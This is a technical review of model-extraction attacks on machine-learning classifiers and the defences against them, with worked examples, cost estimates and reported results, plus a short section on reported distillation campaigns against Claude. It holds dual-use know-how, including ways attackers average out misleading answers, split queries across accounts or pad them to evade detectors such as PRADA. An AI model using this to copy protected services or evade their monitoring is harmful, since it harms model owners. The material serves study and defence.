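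4. Learning to tell them apart requires in-distribution data or equivalent knowledge.
5. Once the attacker has that data, the target's answers are worth no more than ordinary labels.
6. Labelling services sell ordinary labels, sometimes for less than the queries would cost.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's, and that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat.

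A linear example illustrates the second step. Inputs are points $(x, y)$ with $x$ between 0 and 100, and the boundary is the line $y = \alpha x$. Real inputs have $x$ between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, the attacker only needs to find $\alpha$ and can query anywhere.

Suppose the boundary follows a different line in each of the two outer regions. Each new line adds a slope and an intercept, so the attacker must find five parameters. With two lines in each outer region, the attacker must find nine. Shafran and colleagues calculate that the minimum number of data points rises from two to six and then to ten, although the boundary among real inputs hasn't changed. An attacker who knew that real inputs lie between 20 and 80 could ignore the added lines and would still need only two data points.

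Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of being in-distribution for CIFAR-10. They count an image as in-distribution if the target model gives one class a probability above 90% after its logits are divided by a temperature of 2. Without that division, 59% of random images pass the same test. Changing the temperature doesn't make the images more or less realistic, so the estimate measures the model's confidence and is weak evidence of how rare realistic images are.

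### Comparing answers with true labels

To test the fifth step, Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random part of the target's own training set. The attacker sent only those inputs to the target and trained a copy on the soft labels it returned. They tested two targets, one that classified CIFAR-10 images and one, trained on the MNLI dataset, that classified how one sentence relates to another.

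| Attacker's share of the training data | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target model, for comparison | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Copies trained on soft labels, hard labels and the data set's true labels were almost equally accurate. With 30% of the data, they also learned at about the same speed. Soft labels gave some benefit when the attacker had only 5% of the data.

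This supports the labelling-oracle view for an attacker who holds part of the training set, but that case is unusually favourable to it. Image classifiers usually fit their training images almost perfectly, so the target's hard labels there are nearly the same as the true labels, and its soft labels put nearly all the probability on one class. The target would mislabel about one in 22 new CIFAR-10 images, and its probabilities on them would be more varied. A fairer test would use in-distribution images from outside the target's training set.

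The experiment also measures only accuracy, so the target's answers could still reveal something about its boundary. An attacker who wants to prepare adversarial examples would need to know whether copies trained on those answers agree with the target more often than copies trained on true labels do.

### False boundaries outside the data

Shafran and colleagues also tested what happens when answers to unrealistic inputs stop being informative. They built a hybrid model that gives the original target's answer if the target's confidence is above a threshold, and a made-up answer otherwise. They tried thresholds from 75% to 99%, again with a temperature of 2.

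The made-up answers have to look genuine. For each class, the researchers grouped training examples by their features and chose five reference points. The hybrid model finds the reference point closest to a query, picks a different class from that point's, and draws scores typical of the new class. Neighbouring queries can therefore get different false labels, which creates boundaries unrelated to the task.

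The attacker had some of the target's training data and could send extra queries from another source. These were either house-number photographs, as many as there were training images, or 20 million queries generated by DFME. The extra queries helped much less against the hybrid model, where the copy's accuracy fell close to or below what the attacker could achieve without them. Attackers with the least training data lost the most accuracy. The drop was smaller for some text queries because they resembled the target's own data.

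The hybrid model hides the original boundary even for real inputs. On the boundary, at least two classes tie for the highest probability, so none can exceed 50%. That is below every threshold in the experiment, so all queries on or near the boundary get made-up answers, however realistic they are. This means the test doesn't isolate the effect of queries outside the data.

The hybrid-model experiment does show that an ordinary target's answers to queries unlike real inputs are useful, since replacing them made the copies worse. Shafran and colleagues accept this and explain that these answers let the attacker infer the boundary among real inputs. They used the hybrid model to test their hypothesis and don't propose it as a defence, though some defences also give misleading answers to unusual queries.

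### When outside queries help

Outside queries help most when the attacker has little in-distribution data. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments with ordinary targets, these queries improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when a CIFAR-10 attacker had 1% of the training data, but by no more than 1.4% when the attacker had half of it.

With 500 CIFAR-10 training images and 49,500 house-number photographs, the copy reached 75.33% accuracy using soft labels and 68.14% using hard labels. The soft-label result is only about four percentage points lower than with 5,000 training images and no other queries. When random noise replaced the photographs, accuracy fell to 47.24% with soft labels and 26.43% with hard labels. Label type mattered less with 5,000 training images plus noise, where the gap between soft and hard labels was 1.25 points.

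DFME used no real images and made a copy that was 88.1% accurate, better than the copy trained on 10% of the training data but worse than the one trained on half. Shafran and colleagues treat this as an exception, because a very large query budget can make up for missing data. But 20 million queries cover only a tiny fraction of the input space. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph could only be 0 or 1, there would be $2^{3072}$ possible images. DFME must work because the target's answers to unrealistic images help the copy classify real ones.

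The second step of the argument fits a possible target, such as the hybrid model, better than it fits the ordinary image classifiers that researchers have attacked. The fifth step has better support, but only for an attacker who already has plenty of in-distribution data.

### Do the 2025 results weaken the argument?

Shafran and colleagues also say that an attacker without in-distribution data needs many queries, unless queries from outside the distribution happen to be informative. In 2025, Oliynyk tested an attack with no in-distribution data and few queries. It used only hard labels and at most 45,000 images from Stable Diffusion as queries, slightly fewer than CIFAR-10 has training images. The resulting copies performed about as well as those from earlier data-free attacks that used a hundred times as many queries.

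This attacker also used prior knowledge from other sources. The attacker set up the diffusion model to imitate the target's subject matter, and two of the three network designs used for the copies had been pre-trained on ImageNet. Anyone can download both kinds of model, so the result weakens the claim that such knowledge must be expensive, but it doesn't show that an attacker can succeed without it.

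It's also unclear what the target's answers contributed, because someone who asks a diffusion model for a picture of a truck already has a rough label for the image. Comparing copies trained on labels from the prompts with copies trained on the target's answers would show whether the queries added anything.

MetaDFME, also from 2025, used 10 million hard labels, so it fits the exception for very large budgets.

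Oliynyk also found that copies reproduced the target's answers much better where the target was right than where it was wrong. This suggests that the copies learned the task better than they learned the target's own boundary, as the labelling-oracle view predicts, although two independently trained classifiers would show some of the same pattern. However, in a review of 44 papers, Oliynyk found that every paper that compared soft and hard labels got better copies from soft labels. A target's probabilities therefore often contribute something that ordinary labels don't.

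### What a copy costs

Shafran and colleagues work out the costs for CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, including its 10,000 test images. They treat the images as free, since anyone can collect similar ones from the web. Labelling all of them would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon, which charged 4 cents per image. If an attack needs $n$ queries and the attacker pays nothing for the inputs, copying costs less than labelling as long as

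$$\text{price per query} < \frac{\$2{,}400}{n}$$

At $2,400, the limit is $0.00012 per query for DFME, which uses 20 million queries, and $0.80 per query for an attacker who needs only 3,000. Shafran and colleagues say the calculation for DFME assumes the owner used Google's service, but $2,400 is Amazon's figure. Google's figure of $2,000 would lower the limits to $0.0001 and about $0.67.

The table compares these limits, based on Amazon's figure, with the total cost. The cost assumes $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues reported for Google in 2016. The table also includes DisGUIDE, which trains two copies, and E3, which uses ImageNet photographs.

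| Attack | Queries | Highest price per query at which it pays | Cost at $0.50 per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFME | 20 million | $0.00012 | $10,000 |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | $0.0003 | $4,000 |
| E3 | 100,000 | $0.024 | $50 |
| Part of the original data | 3,000 | $0.80 | $1.50 |

At that price, DFME would cost about four times as much as labelling the whole data set. Shafran and colleagues say that even a minimal price per query makes DFME uneconomical, but this depends on what counts as minimal. At the $0.0001 per query that Amazon charged for the early extraction experiments, DFME would cost $2,000, slightly less than Amazon's labelling would.

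The limit of $0.80 per query is too high because it is based on comparing the price of 3,000 answers with that of 60,000 labels, which don't produce equally good classifiers. Even with 10% of the training data, the copy was only 79.21% accurate. If true labels work as well as the target's answers, the attacker could have the same 3,000 images labelled for $120. Querying the target is then worthwhile only below 4 cents per query.

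These calculations understate the cost of the attacks because they leave out the attacker's computing costs and the queries needed to find good training settings. They also leave out what the owner spent designing and training the target, so they may understate the appeal of copying it.

Everyday photographs are also unusually cheap to collect and label. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the target may be the cheapest source of labels for medical data. If an expert charged $5 per image, for example, labelling 60,000 images would cost $300,000, so 20 million queries would be cheaper at any price below 1.5 cents each. But an attacker may have no suitable medical images to send, and data-free attacks, which could work without them, have mostly been tested on small pictures of everyday objects, digits and clothing.

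### Reported copying campaigns

The largest reported campaigns copied the outputs of language models, not the decision boundaries of classifiers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, with over 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. These figures come from an affected company and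 from the US government. When the White House made a similar accusation in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In the memo, the White House also said that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The number of exchanges with Claude isn't comparable to DFME's 20 million queries, because a language model can return pages of text or code in one exchange, while a classifier returns a label or a short list of probabilities.

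## Defences that change the answers

A provider can make its classifier harder to copy by returning less informative answers or by making some of them wrong. Because answers that help honest users also help copiers, these defences reduce leakage at the expense of usefulness. Zhao and colleagues list this trade-off among the main unsolved problems of existing defences. It is hardest to avoid when the attacker has realistic images. If a service labels 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, about 95% of the labels an attacker gets for such photographs are also correct.

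Researchers usually measure a defended service's usefulness by its accuracy on ordinary test images, and its leakage by the accuracy of a copy trained on its answers. *MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) describes the provider's goal as making the copy as inaccurate as possible while keeping the service's accuracy for honest users above a chosen threshold.

Accuracy depends only on the top label, so it doesn't measure the harm to users who rely on the probabilities. Researchers therefore often limit the $\ell_1$ distance between the original and returned probabilities. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, allowed several defences a distance of up to 1.0. This limit is generous because a service could change probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.49 and 0.51, which would change the label.

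### Rounding and top labels

Rounding alters the answers least. With two classes, a probability given to one decimal place can take 11 values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits, compared with 16.6 bits at five decimal places. At the point (2, 2) in the plane example, the service would return 0.7 instead of 0.731. The attacker could then tell only that the difference between the logits is between 0.62 and 1.10, while the true difference is 1.

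Rounding also disrupts the forward differences that DFME and MAZE use to train their generators. In the plane example, a shift of 0.001 changes the probability by at most 0.00035, so the service nearly always returns the same rounded answer for both queries. This problem doesn't affect a generator that learns from the disagreement between two copies.

A service that returns only the top label reveals less than one that rounds its probabilities. Honest users get the same accuracy but can no longer tell a confident answer from a doubtful one. The effect on the attacker's copy depends on the queries. Wang and Luan compare defences for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the attacker used proxy photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, top-label answers lowered the copy's accuracy from 87.32% to 83.51%, and rounding lowered it to 86.91%. With synthetic queries from a form of Jacobian augmentation, top-label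 answers lowered it from 75.50% to 62.55%.

Returning only the top label (a hard label) doesn't stop methods designed for that setting, such as DisGUIDE, and sometimes it doesn't put the attacker at a disadvantage. Wang and Luan copied a classifier of tissue images, using unrelated pictures as queries. The copy was 36.32% accurate with hard labels and 34.69% with soft labels. The survey's text gives slightly different figures from its table, but accuracy is higher with hard labels in both.

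### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who developed Knockoff Nets, also proposed a defence called prediction poisoning. It chooses the altered probabilities that most misdirect the copy's training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, describe it as maximising the angle between the gradient the copy would get from the true answer and the one it gets from the altered answer. With a limit $\beta$ on the change, the objective is

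$$\max_{\tilde{p}} \; \angle\big(g(\tilde{p}),\, g(p)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde{p} - p \rVert_1 \le \beta$$

Here $p$ is the target's true list of probabilities, $\tilde{p}$ is the list it returns, and $g$ is the gradient of the copy's loss when it trains on that answer. The provider can't see the copy, so it has to calculate the gradients on a model of its own.

Suppose the copy gives A a probability of 0.60 at (2, 2), where the target gives 0.73. Training on the true answer would raise the copy's probability. If the service returns 0.55 instead, training lowers it, which moves the copy away from the target. An honest user still gets the label A.

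In the example, a copy that keeps training on 0.55 will eventually give A a probability of 0.55 at that point, so it will still choose the right label. If the service never changes the top label, a copy that matched all its altered answers would have the target's decision boundary. The defence therefore works only if the copy doesn't match them perfectly. An attacker can also ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels.

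Cheng and colleagues tested prediction poisoning on a 34-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with changes to the probabilities limited to 1.0. The network's accuracy for honest users fell only from 94.91% to 94.58%, while the accuracy of DFME's copy fell from 87.36% to 78.06%. Random changes within the same limit lowered the copy's accuracy only to 84.28%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Against DFMS-HL, which uses only hard labels, poisoning lowered the copy's accuracy only from 84.67% to 84.06%.

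### Misleading answers to unusual inputs

A provider can limit the harm to honest users by altering only the answers to suspicious queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi's adaptive misinformation gives misleading probabilities for inputs that a detector judges to be unlike the training data. Shafran and colleagues' false-boundary test used a similar mechanism.

Gurve and colleagues point out that the detector can misjudge ordinary inputs, in which case honest users get wrong answers. In their method, MisGUIDE, the detector is a pre-trained vision transformer, a type of image network. When it flags a query, the service randomly returns either the correct answer or a wrong one. Because MisGUIDE can change the label itself, it also works for services that return only hard labels. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report that it better balances keeping accuracy high for honest users with keeping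 the copy's accuracy low than earlier defences that alter answers.

If the detector flags 95% of generated images and 5% of ordinary ones, and the service gives a wrong answer to half the flagged queries, then 47.5% of the answers the attacker receives are wrong, compared with 2.5% of those honest users receive.

That 2.5% is concentrated among users with unusual inputs, such as a hospital with a new type of scanner, who may be the least able to notice a mistake. The usual measure of usefulness hardly counts them, because the test images come from the same source as the training images.

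If the service chooses at random each time, an attacker can also average out the errors by repeating queries, and the number of repeats per query grows only logarithmically. With ten classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other nine, the correct label makes up half the replies in this example and each wrong label about 6%. Sending each query five times would still increase DFME's total from 20 million queries to 100 million. If the service stored its wrong answers to prevent averaging, an honest user who tried again would get the same mistake.

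This approach assumes that attackers' queries look unusual. Cheng and colleagues consider that assumption increasingly unreliable, because large models train on varied public data and attackers can collect similar data. It holds better for DFME than for E3 or DiMEx, whose queries look realistic.

### Limiting what an attacker can recover

An attacker who knows the defence may be able to undo it. They can apply it to their own model, where they see both the original and the altered answers, and learn to turn altered answers back into the originals. Chen and colleagues name two attacks that try to recover the original probabilities, D-DAE and pBayes, as the greatest threat to their defence.

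Whether an attacker can recover the original probabilities depends on how much information the altered answer still contains. A service that squares each probability and rescales the results turns 0.73 into 0.88, but anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. Rounding both 0.68 and 0.73 to 0.7 removes information, so no amount of processing can reveal from that answer which one was the original.

According to Wang and Luan, ModelGuard optimises its changes to a classifier's answers to balance how much information they leak against how useful they are. Their comparison includes two versions, ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S. With proxy photographs, a copy trained directly on ModelGuard-W's answers was 75.06% accurate, but pBayes raised this to 85.63%. ModelGuard-S looked weaker at first because the corresponding copy was 84.11% accurate, but none of the seven training methods in the comparison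 raised that above 85.36%.

### QUEEN

QUEEN tracks how much of each class a series of queries has covered and alters its answers more severely once the total passes a threshold. The method is based on Chen and colleagues' observation that attackers' queries tend to cover all the classes more broadly than ordinary use does.

The provider passes its training images through the early layers of the target model, which turn each image into a list of features, and averages the features within each class to find the class's centre. A query counts as more sensitive the closer it lies to the centre of its class:

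$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar{d}}{\bar{d}}\right)$$

In this formula, $r$ is the query's distance from the centre, $\bar{d}$ is the average distance for the class, and erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The sensitivity is about 0.92 at the centre, 0.5 at the average distance and 0.08 at twice that distance.

The method treats each query as a small ball in feature space and keeps a running total of the share of the sensitive region that the balls fill. While the total is below the threshold, the service slightly shifts each query's features, which blurs the probabilities. Above the threshold, the service tries to reverse the copy's training step. It estimates the copy's answer by averaging the answers of several models trained on parts of the service's own data, then returns probabilities that push the copy in the opposite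 direction.

In the example at (2, 2), the copy's probability of A is 0.60 and the true answer is 0.73. Reversing the step exactly would require an answer of 0.47, which is as far below 0.60 as the true answer is above it. But that would change the label to B, so the service can't always reverse the step completely without giving its user a wrong label.

QUEEN protects the centres of the classes because Chen and colleagues found that training on images near the centres produced better classifiers than training on images far from them. Adaptive misinformation instead alters the answers to unusual inputs, so the two defences rest on different assumptions about which queries are most valuable to an attacker. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker trains with cross-entropy or KL divergence, but DFME uses the $\ell_1$ distance.

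### A common comparison

Wang and Luan compare these defences on the same CIFAR-10 target. The table gives the copy's accuracy when it trains directly on the returned answers, and its highest accuracy with any of the training methods tested, which include using only the top labels and trying to recover the original probabilities. Reverse sigmoid is an older defence that distorts the probabilities but keeps the top label.

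| Defence | Proxy photographs, direct training | Proxy photographs, best method | Jacobian augmentation, direct training | Jacobian augmentation, best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.32% | 87.86% | 75.50% | 75.50% |
| Rounding | 86.91% | 87.37% | 73.38% | 74.46% |
| Top label only | 83.51% | 86.16% | 62.55% | 63.28% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 84.86% | 86.58% | 66.54% | 72.48% |
| Prediction poisoning | 83.61% | 87.20% | 53.32% | 67.45% |
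| Adaptive misinformation | 82.84% | 87.13% | 59.56% | 74.99% |
| ModelGuard-W | 75.06% | 85.63% | 38.13% | 63.46% |
| ModelGuard-S | 84.11% | 85.36% | 61.55% | 66.57% |
| QUEEN | 10.00% | 84.24% | 10.00% | 65.33% |

QUEEN lowers the copy's accuracy to the level of guessing against direct training, but by only 3.6 points against the best method that uses proxy photographs. No other defence in the table does better against that method. The defences have more effect against Jacobian augmentation, where returning only the top label works best.

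Choosing the best method after seeing the results favours the attacker, who may have no test images for comparing copies. But an attacker who always used pBayes would do almost as well. With proxy photographs, pBayes produced copies that were at least 84.04% accurate against every defence.

The table doesn't include honest users' accuracy. Wang and Luan say only that the defences operated under fixed limits on the loss of usefulness, following the procedure of the ModelGuard paper, which also introduced pBayes. The comparison leaves out every attack that trains a generator, including DFME, MAZE, DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE, so it doesn't show how well these defences work against data-free extraction, where wrong answers might harm the training of both the generator and the copy.

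### MISLEADER

Cheng and colleagues tested MISLEADER against two of the missing attacks, DFME and DFMS-HL. Their method doesn't try to identify suspicious queries. The provider replaces the target model with a new model $D$, trained to agree with the target on ordinary images while being hard to imitate:

$$\min_{D} \max_{S} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\mathcal{L}(V(x), D(x))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tilde{P}}\big[\mathcal{L}(S(x), D(x))\big]$$

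$V$ is the original target, $S$ is a simulated copy, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures disagreement. The first average is over the training images $P$, and the second is over $\tilde{P}$, which contains cropped, flipped, distorted and recoloured versions of those images as a stand-in for an attacker's queries. $S$ is trained to match $D$, while $D$ is trained to make that difficult, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this gets compared with agreement on ordinary images. *BODAME* (2021) had already described defence as an optimisation problem that contains the attacker's own, using simpler models than *MISLEADER*.

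The provider trains three replacements with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities. The difference matters because, when Cheng and colleagues attacked each replacement separately, the copies that shared its architecture were the most accurate.

The table gives results for 34-layer targets and 18-layer copies. DFME had 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100, while DFMS-HL had 8 million and 10 million, respectively.

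| Data set | Defence | Honest users' accuracy | Copy's accuracy, DFME | Copy's accuracy, DFMS-HL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.91% | 87.36% | 84.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | MISLEADER | 95.46% | 40.70% | 71.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 76.71% | 58.72% | 72.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | MISLEADER | 78.15% | 15.28% | 55.82% |

These are large reductions, and honest users lose nothing on average. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026), a paper on protecting language models, lists MISLEADER among defences that typically make a service worse for honest users, but these results show the opposite for image classifiers. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to using several models, but the provider has to run all three for each query.

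MISLEADER is much weaker against attacks that use only hard labels. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the accuracy of DFMS-HL's copy by 14 points, compared with 47 for DFME's. Three earlier defences that change the target's training or structure brought DFME's copy down to between 47% and 54%, so MISLEADER beats the best of them by about six points. The undefended CIFAR-100 result for DFMS-HL is far above the roughly 44% that Sanyal and colleagues reported with the same number of queries, perhaps because the attacker's reference images were more like the target's data.

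Cheng and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to MISLEADER for future work. Such an attacker could train a group of copies with different architectures, or query with realistic images, on which MISLEADER's answers are at least as accurate as the original target's. Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER beat the other defences by more than 5% in many cases against Knockoff Nets, but that attack doesn't adapt to the defence.

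### Altering answers only near the boundary

None of the defences so far has both a proven limit on the harm to users and a guaranteed minimum error for the attacker. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove both for a different kind of service, which predicts a list of costs from information about the user and returns the decision with the lowest total cost. For example, a video platform might predict how likely a user is to click on each of five types of video and choose which types to recommend. The attacker sees the decisions but not the predicted costs.

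Suppose the service chooses amounts $w_1$ and $w_2$ between 0 and 1, and predicts a cost per unit of −1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The best decision is (1, 0), with a total cost of −1. If the second cost were slightly below zero, the best decision would be (1, 1). The predicted costs therefore lie close to a boundary between two decisions, and returning (1, 1) by mistake raises the user's total cost by only 0.001.

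The defence makes use of such near-ties:

1. The service finds the best decision and every neighbouring decision that would become best if the list of costs, seen as an arrow, turned by an angle of at most $\epsilon$.
2. If there are no such neighbours, it returns the best decision.
3. Otherwise it picks one of these candidates at random and stores the choice. Whenever the same set of candidates comes up again, it returns the same decision.

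Storing the choices prevents an attacker from averaging the answers to a repeated query. Elmachtoub and colleagues compare this defence with adding fresh random noise to the predicted costs, which an attacker can study by repeating a query. In their experiments on synthetic problems, the noise also raised the attacker's error less than the stored choices did for the same loss to users.

The loss to a user, called regret, is the extra cost of the returned decision according to the service's own predictions. On average it is at most

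$$L\,\epsilon\;\mathbb{E}\lVert c \rVert$$

where $L$ is the largest distance between two possible decisions, $\epsilon$ is in radians, and $\lVert c \rVert$ is the length of the list of predicted costs. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the bound.

The other theorem concerns the angle between the attacker's predicted costs and the true ones. Let $\psi(x)$ be the angle between the true costs and the nearest boundary, and $m(x)$ the number of candidates. If the attacker's model treats practically every returned decision as the best one, its average error is at least

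$$\mathbb{E}\left[\psi(x)\left(1 - \frac{1}{m(x)}\right)\right]$$

The term in brackets is zero when there is only one candidate. When there are more, $\psi(x)$ is at most $\epsilon$, so the guaranteed error is always smaller than $\epsilon$. In one experiment $\epsilon$ was 0.0015, so the guaranteed error was less than 0.09 degrees. After 3,000 queries, the attacker's median error was higher than without the defence, but it was still falling. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who takes the defence into account, for example by ignoring answers that seem to come from near a boundary.

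Elmachtoub and colleagues show that a classifier returning hard labels is a special case, with the classes as decisions and the negative scores as costs. In the plane example, all inputs near the line $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ have the same two candidates, A and B, so they all get the same stored answer. If that answer is A and $\epsilon$ is about one degree, the service's boundary moves to $x_1 + x_2 = 2.9$. An attacker who learns this line can copy the service perfectly but has the wrong boundary for the original model.

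Neither guarantee applies directly to a deep classifier. The bound on harm counts a mistake between two nearly equal scores as a small loss, but the user still gets a wrong label. The bound therefore doesn't limit how many labels are wrong, and nobody knows in advance how many inputs to a deep network will have nearly tied scores. The minimum error applies to linear predictors and to attackers who fit practically all the altered answers. It is measured by the angles between predicted costs, not by the copy's accuracy or its agreement with the target. E3's results suggest that an attacker who only wants an accurate classifier may hardly need answers from near the boundary.

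## Defences that watch queries, raise their price or identify a copy

A provider who returns the model's true answers can still look for signs of copying in the queries, make suspicious queries more expensive, or try to prove later that another model is a copy. These defences reduce accuracy only slightly for honest users, but monitoring may wrongly flag a customer with unusual images, and an ownership test may wrongly identify an independently trained model as a copy.

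### Distances between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) examine the distances between one user's queries. They expect these distances to follow a roughly normal distribution if the user is honest. An attacker who makes new queries by shifting old ones by a fixed step produces many distances of almost the same size, which show up as a spike in the distribution.

For each new query, PRADA finds the most similar earlier query with the same label and records the distance between the two. To save memory, it compares new queries only with a selection of the old ones. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

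$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance, $\bar{x}$ is the average distance, and the constants $a_i$ describe how a normal sample would be spread out. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed, and PRADA raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a threshold.

The table gives the number of queries each attack made before PRADA detected it. Juuti and colleagues themselves developed the attacks in the third and fourth columns of counts.

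| Target and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr's line search | Jacobian augmentation | Variant with large steps | Random colour changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

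The 0.1% figure excludes one group of simulated users who sent successive pictures of the same road sign, as a car would while approaching it. These users set off many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94 because the pictures are very similar within a sequence but not across sequences.

The false-alarm rates are also per block of 50 queries, not per user. Each simulated user sent 120 blocks, so if false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 0.6% per block would flag about half of the users at least once, and a rate of 0.1% would flag 11%.

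*D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works against Jacobian augmentation but is unsuitable against Knockoff Nets, DFME and DFMS. An attacker who sends photographs from a single collection, as in Knockoff Nets, doesn't control the distances between them, so those distances can look as natural as an honest user's. An attacker can also imitate normal distances by adding useless queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this would take at least 4 to 11 times as many queries, and every simple method they tried for making the useless queries failed.

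### Estimating what a user has learned

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, measure how good a copy a user could already have made. Their monitor covers decision trees. It trains its own tree $T_u$ on a user's queries and answers, then tests it on a validation set $S$ from the model's owner. The tree's leaves divide $S$ into groups $S_l$, and the information gain is the resulting drop in entropy:

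$$IG(S, T_u) = H(S) - \sum_l \frac{|S_l|}{|S|} H(S_l)$$

The extraction status is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree. Suppose the validation set has 50 records of class A and 50 of class B, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the owner's tree separates them perfectly. The monitor's tree has two leaves, one with 40 As and 10 Bs and the other with 10 As and 40 Bs. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits and the status is 28%, even though the tree classifies 80% of the records correctly. An owner who reads the status as accuracy would set the alarm threshold too high.

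A second version stores no queries. For each leaf of the owner's tree, the monitor keeps the smallest and largest value of every feature among the queries that ended up there. These values define a box, and the status is the share of each class's volume that the boxes cover, weighted by how common the class is. The method suits trees because each leaf, unlike a neural network's regions, is itself a box, so if two queries reach the same leaf, every point in the box between them does too.

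Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four BigML data sets, using random queries and the tree-extraction attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The box-based status followed the accuracy of the attacker's copy more closely than the entropy-based status did. Kesarwani and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Juuti and colleagues suspect it may be high, because an honest customer can have good reasons to explore much of the input space.

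Splitting queries among accounts weakens any monitor that judges each account separately. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore also calculate the extraction status for groups of users. In one test, after ten attackers had each sent 1,000 queries, the highest status was 28% for a single user and 69% for a group of five.

### The order of queries

Thesia and Suthar designed the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble to detect their own attack, DiMEx, whose queries look like ordinary pictures. One of the defence's two checks compares the main model's label with those of several smaller models, each trained on part of the data, and flags the query if too few of them agree.

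The second check tests whether a user's recent queries move in a consistent direction. The main model turns each query into a list of features $h_t$, and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is the step from one query to the next. The statistic is the average cosine of the angle between successive steps. Thesia and Suthar expect it to be about 0 for honest users, whose queries are unrelated, and positive for an attacker who keeps moving towards a goal.

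The value for honest users should be about −0.5, because the steps $h_1 - h_0$ and $h_2 - h_1$ both contain $h_1$, with opposite signs. If the queries are independent and their features have variance $\sigma^2$, the product of the two steps averages $-\sigma^2$, while the squared length of each averages $2\sigma^2$. The value would be 0 if the steps themselves were independent.

DiMEx also sends its images in clusters, with independent random changes around a common centre. The statistic should therefore be near −0.5 within a cluster too, and only the moves between clusters could show a direction. Images from a car approaching a road sign might well produce a positive value.

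On CIFAR-10, Thesia and Suthar report that the two checks together cut the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 21.6%, compared with a cut to 61.2% with PRADA. The first check alone cut it to 55.4% and the second alone to 41.2%. They don't define the success rate, and they tested only one attack, DiMEx. They report a 1.4% loss of accuracy for honest users but no false-alarm rate. Given the problem with the second statistic, the result needs independent confirmation.

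### Whether attackers query near the boundary

Like many detectors, the agreement check relies on attackers querying near the decision boundary and honest users not doing so. Both assumptions are doubtful. BAM and QEDG aim for a boundary, but E3 and Knockoff Nets send ordinary photographs. Honest users may also send mostly difficult cases. For example, a clinic that can judge clear scans itself might submit only the ambiguous ones.

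*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) measures each query's privacy cost, an estimate of how much the answer reveals about the training data. The researchers train 50 or 250 models on separate parts of the owner's data and let them vote on each query. A clear majority gives the query a low privacy cost, and a split vote gives it a high one. The table shows each attack's average privacy cost per query, calculated from the paper's totals, as a multiple of the honest user's. The MixMatch attack combines a few thousand answers with unlabelled images like those in the target's training data.

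| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixMatch | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jacobian augmentation | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Knockoff Nets, random photographs | 2.06 | 1.98 | 1.18 |
| DFME | 2.70 | 2.30 | 1.28 |

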